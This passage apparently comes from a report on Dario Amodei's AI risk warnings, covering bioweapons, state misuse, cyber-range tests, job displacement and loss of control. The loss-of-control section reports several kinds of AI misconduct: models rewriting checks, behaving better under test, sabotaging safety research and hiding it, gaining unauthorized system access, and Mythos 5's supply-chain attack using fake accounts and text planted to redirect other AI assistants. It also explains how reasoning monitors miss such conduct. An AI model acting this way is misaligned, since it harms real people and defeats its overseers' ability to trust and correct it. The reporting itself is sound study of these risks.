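An attacker would need materials as well as advice. Some companies make genetic material to order and could check each order for dangerous sequences, but no US federal rule required this when Amodei wrote. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supports compulsory screening, which would reduce the risk from skilled attackers as well as from amateurs with AI, but he thinks AI models would still need safeguards.

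The objection Amodei respects most is that people who want to commit mass murder may not want to do it with a disease. It might infect them too, it is hard to aim at anyone in particular, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Most of them may also lack the patience for months of careful work. Amodei finds this plausible enough that he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he calls it "very flimsy protection". Ideological terrorists can be patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and a single successful attack could kill millions.

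The Aum Shinrikyo cult had skilled members and wanted to kill, but it used a gas in its subway attack, so a murderous group with some scientific ability does not necessarily cause an epidemic. However, if Amodei is right that only a lack of ability stopped the cult from using a contagious agent, it is also the kind of group that AI would help.

Better medicine would make such an attack less deadly. Amodei hopes for quicker detection, better protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and vaccines that scientists can rapidly adapt to a new virus. He still expects attackers to have the advantage, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organize every part of the response. An outbreak that doubled every week would grow more than 250-fold in the two months he thought enough to approve a COVID-19 vaccine, before most people had received a dose.

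### How governments could use AI to seize power

Amodei fears biology most among the means of destruction, but he thinks people should probably worry substantially more about the use of AI to gain or hold power. He reasons that dictators depend on police officers, soldiers and censors to carry out their orders, and some of these people will refuse if the orders are cruel enough. AI systems could do the same jobs without refusing.

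Surveillance is the clearest case. A government can already collect more messages and recordings than its officials could ever go through, and the labour of sorting them has so far offered some protection. Powerful AI could go through them all and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so. It might also break into almost any computer system to get more material. Amodei thinks the law could fail to prevent this even in the United States, where recording all conversations in public places would probably be constitutional.

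Amodei also expects propaganda to become more personal. An AI companion that had known someone for years could shape their opinions far more effectively than a television channel or a social media feed. Armed drones could suppress protests as well as fight wars, and a few people could command millions of them. An AI adviser, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck" after the nineteenth-century German statesman, could plan how to use all these tools together.

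Amodei lists China's Communist Party first among possible abusers because it combines strength in AI with autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state, which has already used AI to repress the Uyghurs. He lists democracies second. Their protections work partly because abuse requires many people to cooperate, and AI reduces the number needed. He is less worried about autocracies that have large data centres but can't build frontier models, although they could seize the data centres and use the AI running there.

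China already uses AI for surveillance, but most of the other misuses described here are forecasts that depend on powerful AI. Amodei accepts that other countries could build defences, such as drones to stop drones, but only if their AI were similarly strong. He worries that the leading country could pull further ahead by using each generation of AI to build the next. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror with powerful AI, because AI might locate submarines or let a country win influence so gradually that no moment seemed to justify a nuclear response. He admits that AI may prove unable to do either.

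His argument about repression at home depends on fewer assumptions. Even if several great powers had equally good AI and none could conquer another, each government could still use its AI against its own citizens, who would have nothing comparable.

Amodei's main remedy is to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He thinks China is several years behind the United States in producing such chips in quantity, and that those years are critical. The policy would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which gives him a commercial reason to favour it but doesn't make him wrong. He wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. It doesn't settle whether democracies should build autonomous weapons, which they and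 autocracies both have good military reasons to want. Amodei asks only for great caution with these weapons and for more than a handful of people to control them.

Governments might also misuse biology. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active programmes to develop biological and chemical weapons. These states have trained scientists, so the argument about unskilled loners doesn't apply to them. AI could speed up their work for the same reason it could speed up a drug company's.

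### Hacking and the Zero Energy test

States have already misused AI for hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a state-linked hacking campaign that used Claude. Two months later Amodei wrote that AI-led cyberattacks had taken place at a large scale, including for state espionage, and that he expected AI to become the main way of conducting them. He gave cyberattacks less space than biology because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

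On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on current models' ability to attack computer networks in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The results come from a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier, weakly defended range. It completed the 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts.

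Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows networks for office work, administration and research. Zorz (2026) describes the task in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without any passwords for it, and had to obtain a secret that would give it administrative control of the research network. AISI told the models the goal but nothing about how to reach it. Unlike in earlier ranges, it had not planted a weakness for them to find.

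| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

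GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is hard to explain by luck. If its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. Its success rate on a real company's network is much less certain.

Zorz lists several conditions that made the attack easier. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team was watching or responding, so a model could work for 15 hours without anyone noticing. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the machines meant to block them. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organizations now use. But it also had none of the neglected old systems that real attackers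 often find, and AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment that the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI, also reports a large improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed more than 60% of them, so the perfect scores on Zero Energy don't mean that the model can break into any system. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless thinks that defenders should change their plans, and its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) applies the warning to organizations of every kind.

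AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary OpenAI customer could not expect the same help. A government that trained its own model, or stole one, would not be held back by those safeguards. For such a government, the low cost of each attempt may matter more than the models' skill, because states already employ expert hackers but not enough to attack every interesting network at once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

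### What AI added to the Binance theft

At the end of October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in what could be the largest financial theft ever. The operation had begun in June. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* summarizes the exchange's first account, in which the hackers used a fake job interview and hidden software to get into two engineers' computers. They later used a third engineer's computer to take the money.

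Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that nearly every step was traditional. The hackers used a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. The one exception came on 20 October, when the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers.

Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, which gives him a reason to stress fake interviews. Yet he recommends that engineers protect themselves for free by running unfamiliar code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. He shows only that the hackers didn't need AI for the other steps. They could still have used it, without leaving evidence, to write the recruiter's messages or plan the operation.

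Others see AI as a larger part of the problem. Ingham (2026) reports in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* that Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, told the Oxford Union that the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day and that AI is helping the attackers. That explanation is convenient for Zhao, because Binance has just lost billions and blaming AI makes the theft look less like a failure of the exchange's own security. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to "turbocharge" such crimes soon, but that prediction concerns later thefts and doesn't explain this one.

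The theft doesn't contradict the Zero Energy results, because the hackers relied on real employees who could be looking for another job, and AISI's network had none. An engineer who ran a fake employer's code on a work computer would have to admit to job hunting to report it. Segal does not know whether that happened at Binance, but he advises companies to promise in advance that they won't punish anyone for such a report. AI that finds software flaws would not remove this weakness, and an attacker who can get in by offering someone a job may not need such AI.

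## Economic disruption

Economic disruption, unlike misuse, doesn't require anyone to intend harm. An employer may buy an AI system that drafts reports well, and the graduate the employer would once have hired to write them is out of work. Amodei has put a number and a date on this danger, so readers can track how accurate his forecast is.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

In an interview published by the news site Axios on 28 May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that unemployment could rise to between 10 and 20%. He repeated the jobs forecast in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos and, a few days later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

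The forecast period runs from May 2026 to May 2030 if counted from the Axios interview, and ends in January 2031 if counted from Davos. The forecast therefore can't be proven wrong before 2030, and may never be if each repetition restarts the period.

The forecast covers jobs lost and doesn't subtract the jobs AI might create. Half of today's junior office jobs could disappear while unemployment stayed low, as long as people found other work. Amodei is more cautious about predicting lasting unemployment. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he sees "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss but gives no percentage.

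The figure of one half already allows for slow adoption. In January Amodei expected AI as capable as any human within two years, but he thought companies would take longer to put it to use, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn also reports that in early 2025 Amodei said AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. This turned out to be largely true at Anthropic, but in most other businesses the share was still only 20 to 40% a year later. Amodei was right about the technology but misjudged how fast other companies would adopt it. That is a reason to doubt his forecast about jobs, because AI can only replace workers if employers use it.

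### Why the usual recovery might not come

Economists often respond to such warnings by pointing to earlier technological revolutions. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper by economists at the French Treasury, notes that new jobs made up for the ones lost in those revolutions. It also describes two opposing effects of AI. AI could replace workers whose tasks it can do, but it could also make workers more productive, so that employers want more of them.

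Amodei accepts that labour markets usually work this way. His example in January was farming, where machines first helped with parts of the work and later did nearly all of it, and people moved to factories. Workers can benefit while machines do only part of the job. If a machine does 90% of a job, each worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Employment then stays the same if customers want ten times as much of the product, but if they want only three times as much, the employer needs 30% of the old staff.

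Amodei has several reasons to think AI will be different, one of which is speed. He points out that in only four years, AI went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Retraining for a new profession can take as long, and the profession may have changed by the time the worker qualifies.

Another is that AI is a more general substitute for human thinking. A threshing machine could not do factory work, so a displaced farmhand could take a factory job. Someone who can't get a junior job in finance would normally try consulting or law, which call for similar abilities, but AI is improving at those jobs too. The worker has to find a very different kind of work, perhaps in a trade or in care, and give up most of what they have learned. Developers also train each new model to do what the last one did badly, so AI may soon be able to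 do the tasks still left to people.

A more theoretical objection is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose AI is 1,000 times as productive as a person at research and 10 times as productive at filing. It makes sense to leave the filing to the person, since in an hour spent filing, the AI could have done as much research as a person does in 1,000 hours.

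The principle implies that the person will have work, but it doesn't determine the wage. If an hour of AI costs $1 and the AI files ten times as fast as the person, no employer will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour. If AI is scarce and an hour of it costs $500, the person can earn up to $50. Amodei argues that when AI is thousands of times more productive than people, wages may be very low, and even the small costs of dealing with people may make them not worth hiring. He is right if computing power becomes cheap and plentiful, but if demand for AI keeps exceeding the supply of chips, people could earn a decent living for longer than he expects.

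### American payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), in which three Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP. The sample covers firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how well large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, could do the tasks involved. They then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

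The sample showed no widespread loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Between 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The economists say that employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (from a base of 100, 89 is 19% less than 110). Headlines often cite the 19% rather than the 11% fall.

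By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 36% in May 2030, which is large but short of Amodei's half. But he would not expect linear growth, because he expects AI to improve much faster than that.

Gains in less exposed jobs have offset most of the losses so far. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, which is evidence against the idea that displaced workers can't find other work. But the payroll figures don't show whether the graduates who missed out on office jobs took the less exposed ones, or what they gave up if they did.

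The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Departures also fell, by at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Workers over 25 show no comparable gap. The economists suggest that AI is good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn from years of practice.

They also used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to distinguish two ways of using AI. Youth employment has fallen where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, while employment has been flat or rising where people mostly work on tasks with it. The second pattern is less clear in more recent data.

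### Doubts about the American gap

Fortune (2026) reports that critics disputed the first version of the study as soon as it appeared in August 2025. One rival explanation is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, making it more expensive for companies to expand. The new version deals with this fairly well. The result hardly changes when the economists allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The result also holds when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

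Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Youth employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrinks to 9 points. When they also account for interest rates and remote work, it falls to 8 points, which is small enough to be chance.

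Employers may have lost interest in graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, and the exposed occupations employ many graduates. Or AI may replace the knowledge that graduates bring, in which case the economists remove part of the effect they are trying to measure when they control for education. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right, but they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence for the AI explanation.

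Exposed and unexposed jobs had also started to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The economists write in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that they don't regard this or any single study as definitive. Other researchers have since found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute.

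### France and Canada

The French evidence looks worse at first. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that France's central bank published in October 2026, looked at permanent contracts for people aged 21 to 29. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hiring fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations, which include translators, journalists and financial analysts.

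But young people were also leaving their jobs less often, so 75,000 fewer hires doesn't mean 75,000 fewer jobs. Endings of permanent contracts fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. If 20 of a firm's 100 young employees leave each year, it has to hire 20 to stay the same size. If only 15 leave, it hires 15, so hiring falls by a quarter but no jobs are lost. Bergeaud and colleagues find that total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

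This is still bad for anyone looking for a first job. It is also unclear whether firms have fewer vacancies because their staff are staying in their jobs, or staff are staying because they see few vacancies.

In Canada the link with AI is weaker. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. *AI on the Horizon*, from the Canadian research organization Signal49, reports that hiring has fallen regardless of exposure to AI. A later Statistics Canada study of hiring reached a similar conclusion, judging by the MoneySense headline *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

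| Country | What the researchers counted | Period | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment, ages 22–25 | November 2022 to June 2026 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France | Permanent hires, ages 21–29 | November 2022 to March 2026 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| France | Endings of permanent contracts, ages 21–29 | November 2022 to March 2026 | Down 23% | Down 6% |
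| Canada | Employment | November 2022 to December 2025 | Generally grew | Generally grew |

Some of the disagreement arises because the French 28% and the American 11% measure different things: hiring can fall by a quarter while employment barely changes. The ADP sample also contains more large firms and more exposed occupations than the American economy as a whole, which may exaggerate the gap.

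Mehdi and Frenette note that Canada was also dealing with the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States, and that some of the trends began before AI was widely available. *The Weakest Link*, a study of the Canadian youth labour market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. Hiring fell in jobs unexposed to AI as well as in exposed ones, which makes a general slowdown a more likely cause than AI.

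### How far the studies can show cause

All these studies compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones. This controls for anything that affects every job equally, such as a recession, but not for anything that affects office work in particular. The French economists compared firms that use AI with firms that don't, which seems more direct, but firms choose whether to adopt AI. If growing firms adopt it sooner, their growth could hide the jobs that AI removes, so the lack of a difference in France is only modest evidence that AI doesn't harm employment.

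Employers' reports aren't conclusive either. Signal49 cites a Statistics Canada finding that almost 90% of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. DG Trésor finds that the first redundancies attributed to AI are mostly in finance and IT, but warns that companies sometimes blame AI for cuts they already wanted to make.

AI probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring in the United States, because interest rates alone don't easily explain the age pattern or the link with automation. How much AI explains is unknown, and in Canada it may be very little. None of the data shows anything close to the loss of half of all junior jobs, but the American figures end just after the start of the period Amodei gave for those losses, when AI as capable as he has in mind had not yet reached most offices.

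### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed economic measures alongside rules for testing frontier models. Anthropic published a separate framework on job displacement with the essay and said it intended to commit substantial funds to the framework. Amodei wants governments to start by tracking job losses better, since they have data that companies don't.

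Some measures aim to slow job losses or soften their effects. Wage insurance pays people who have to take a lower-paid job the difference between their old and new salaries. Someone who earned $60,000 and can now find only $45,000 would get up to $15,000 a year, which makes it easier to start again in another field. Tax incentives would reward employers for keeping staff. Governments could also pay for training and help match workers with employers. Amodei concedes that such measures would make the economy less efficient, but he thinks gains from AI would probably make up for this.

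These measures are sensible for people who already have jobs, but in the American and French data, the people who lose out are mostly those who weren't hired. A 23-year-old with no previous salary can't claim wage insurance. Incentives to keep existing staff might make it harder for new workers to find jobs, since a firm that keeps everyone has fewer vacancies. A subsidy for hiring people into their first job would fit the evidence better.

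If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, Amodei expects a large part of the workforce to need long-term income support. He mentions a universal basic income, which would pay everyone regularly, and universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments. Both would reach young people who have never worked, but an account would help them only if the government put in a large sum at the start, because small contributions take decades to grow.

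### The case for taxing the gains

Amodei would pay for this support by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, the profit people make when they sell shares and other assets. He thinks the usual trade-off, in which higher taxes help the poor but slow growth, has generally held because growth is fragile, but that powerful AI may change this by making growth both very fast and very unequal. A country could then give up some growth to share out the rest, and the hard part would be making sure everyone got something.

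In January, Amodei also warned billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

The argument works only if the growth comes soon enough. A basic income of $1,000 a month for some 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. That is more than Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day on Nasdaq, so taxing a few AI companies would not raise nearly enough. The money would have to come from growth across the economy. If companies cut junior jobs several years before AI makes the country much richer, people will need support before the new revenue exists.

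Another difficulty is that the largest gains may go to American companies and their shareholders, while workers in other countries, such as a French accounts clerk, can't draw on American taxes. Amodei calls for democracies to coordinate their economic support, but he doesn't say whether the countries that gain most should pay to support workers elsewhere.

Amodei also asks employers to use AI to do more work with the same people rather than the same work with fewer. Anthropic says it tries to steer customers this way, and the Stanford results give some reason to think this could help young workers. But Amodei admits that any competitive AI company will also have to serve customers who want to cut costs. Kahn reports a further suggestion that very rich companies might one day keep paying employees whose work no longer has economic value. Shareholders seem unlikely to agree to that unless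 a law requires it.

Anthropic stands to gain from Amodei's warning, because telling employers that AI can do half of their junior office work also advertises its product. But his proposal for taxes that Anthropic and its shareholders would have to pay is hard to explain as marketing, and independent economists have found some of the pattern he warned about.

### Who gains and who pays

Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, reports that women hold about 63% of the 4.5 million jobs most exposed to AI in France, compared with 49.5% of all jobs. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff are the most exposed. These women won't necessarily lose their jobs, since AI may help them do the work, but if clerical employment shrinks, they will bear much of the job losses.

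Genre and Parpais describe a central bank survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to bring larger productivity gains and a moderate loss of jobs over the next three years, but no significant fall in their prices. If a firm needs fewer people and charges the same, the savings go to its owners or remaining staff rather than its customers.

The compressed century would mostly benefit different people from those who lose work first. Serious illness is most common late in life, while the first job losses seem to fall on people in their early twenties. Amodei's forecast for office jobs runs to around 2030, but most drugs that researchers are starting on now won't reach patients until later in the 2030s. A graduate who can't find work in 2027 may not benefit from one of those drugs for 40 years. Their parents may benefit much sooner, which the graduate may be glad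 of, but it won't replace the income the graduate is missing.

The same person can lose a career to AI and gain a cure for cancer, which may be worth more to them. But their access to the cure depends partly on their job, because many Americans get health insurance through an employer. Someone who loses an office job to AI could also lose the means to pay for a drug that AI helped discover. Cheaper drugs wouldn't fully solve this, because patients also need doctors, scans and hospital care. Amodei's income support would help, but in the United States it would have to come with health coverage.

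## Loss of human control

People who lost control of an AI system would no longer be able to switch it off, whereas an employer who replaces clerks with one can still do so and hire the clerks back. Amodei put this danger first on his list in January 2026. It is hard to check against evidence because it has never happened. In the closest cases, which were small, an AI system did something its operators didn't want and they then stopped it.

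### How control could slip away

The argument begins with how developers make AI models. A programmer decides what ordinary software does, line by line, but developers train a model like Claude. They start with a huge set of numbers, and a training process adjusts them a little at a time until the model's answers score well. The developers choose the examples and the scoring but not the numbers, and researchers can so far interpret only some of what those numbers do.

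Training can produce an aim that nobody intended, where "aim" means whatever the model's behaviour consistently works towards. Suppose a company trains a model to repair software and scores it by whether automatic checks pass. A model that aims to write correct code and a model that aims to pass the checks by any means will score equally well as long as writing correct code is the easiest way to pass. The difference appears only when a task is too hard to do honestly, because the second model may then rewrite the checks.

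Researchers have produced more alarming examples in staged scenarios. Anthropic uses the term *agentic misalignment* for cases in which a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, such as by protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. In earlier experiments, frontier models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage, though Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Researchers designed these scenarios to elicit misconduct, so the results show that a model can behave this way but not how often it would in ordinary work.

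Tests before release are meant to catch unintended aims, but a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of every 100 real tasks, but recognizes 90 of every 100 tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would see it misbehave in only 2 of every 100 tests, a tenth of the real rate.

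Anthropic concedes part of this risk in its prospectus, for which Amodei, as chief executive, shares legal responsibility. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's statement that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company adds that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

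AI models also increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic says in the prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model could introduce flaws into the next model's training, or into the tests meant to find those flaws. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI risk, describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to make better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

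AISI tested whether models would continue sabotaging AI safety research when placed partway through the sabotage. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Mythos Preview also often tried to hide what it was doing. Continuing sabotage is less worrying than starting it, but a model that reviews other models' work needs to stop any sabotage it finds.

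None of this would take control away from people by itself. A system would also have to keep running after people tried to stop it, for instance by copying itself to computers that its developer couldn't reach. In September, Amodei warned that AI might soon be able to do something like this, with a swarm of agents taking over the internet, and this is one reason he wants to slow training down. For a lasting loss of control, an AI would need a bad aim and the ability to act on it, and people would have to fail to notice in time.

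### The warnings in the prospectus

Anthropic filed the first public version of its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Anthropic warns that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run them without enough safeguards and oversight. It says the danger is greatest if people misuse or weaponize the systems, or give them a lot of autonomy, and that such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

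The company says its safeguards might fail to stop someone from misusing a model, or might not be ready in time because models could improve faster than Anthropic can develop and check safety measures. Ortutay quotes a related warning that, with models contributing to research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". This warning repeats the argument about successors but presents it as a risk to the share price.

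Anthropic also warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Lawyers have good reason to list anything that could conceivably happen, because a company may be sued if it leaves out a risk that comes true and loses very little by including an improbable one. These warnings therefore don't indicate how likely any of the risks are.

Statements about past events are better evidence, because a company can get into legal trouble for giving investors false information. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged behaviour resembling blackmail in AI models, including its own, and attempts to resist shutdown. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One model used a password it had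 found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the four had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

In those cases an evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic later searched its records for similar incidents, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had to use AI because there were too many transcripts for people to read, but its assurance that there were no more such incidents therefore depends partly on one version of Claude correctly judging the behaviour of others.

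Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates the danger. He writes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, which makes Anthropic sound like a normal company. His reading is consistent with the 93 pages, many of which cover topics such as data centres, staff and the loss of large customers.

### The attack on a real software project

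In July 2026, AISI gave several AI models a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which the player must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and ran Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards built into Anthropic's general releases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet.

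In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software to reach the people who use it, on a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted a malicious change to the code and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also left text meant to trick other AI coding assistants into doing things their users hadn't asked for. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

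UK AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says the team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Models had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic counts 9 such runs among Mythos 5's 43. If both counts use the same definition, Mythos 5 was unusual, because the other models took such action in only 1 of their 79 runs.

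Mythos 5 may have mistaken the people it attacked for characters in the exercise. It had been told to hack a simulated network, and it referred to these people as "personas". In August, AISI did not yet know how far the model had believed its targets were fictional, but it did know that the harmful route was not always a last resort. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some runs an agent chose that route immediately, even though it had instructions for solving the challenge as intended.

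### What happened when AISI replayed the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulated internet to replay the attack. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

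With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When it carried on with the task, however, the additions made no difference, and it continued the attack in every run even with all 16. The researchers then added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The explicit prohibition clearly helped a great deal but was not fully reliable.

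An honest mistake is therefore not enough to explain the behaviour, because the model attacked even though it could work out, when asked, that the attack was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have worked better for answering questions than for long, difficult tasks, though they would need details of the training to be sure. If they are right, a developer could get only good answers from a model in a long interview and still learn little about how it will behave twelve hours into a job.

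The reasons Mythos 5 gave were also one-sided. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although plenty of human programmers use such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to go ahead. Some careless errors would probably have supported the opposite conclusion, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning". Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already named motivated reasoning as a fault, along with a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

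The same habit makes models harder to supervise. Many monitoring systems check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and they may miss a problem if the model concludes that nobody real is involved. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason. In the replays, models explicitly considered real-world harm in 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model, so more than 40% of each model's attacks contained no such reasoning for a monitor to find.

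Other models shared this problem with Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it was also more likely to suspect that researchers were testing its alignment. The researchers think this may partly explain its good behaviour. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often for the results to mean much.

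The incident is evidence for some parts of the argument about losing control. A model broke the limits of its task, deceived people and gave bad reasons for it, and newer models may be harder to test. There is much less evidence for the rest. The attack was a means of solving the challenge AISI had set, so it doesn't show that the model had an aim of its own, such as staying in operation or gaining power. People also stopped the attack quickly once they knew about it. But the "hour" is counted from when AISI noticed data leaving its network, and an attack that sent less data might have gone unnoticed for longer.

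### Unintended actions on real websites

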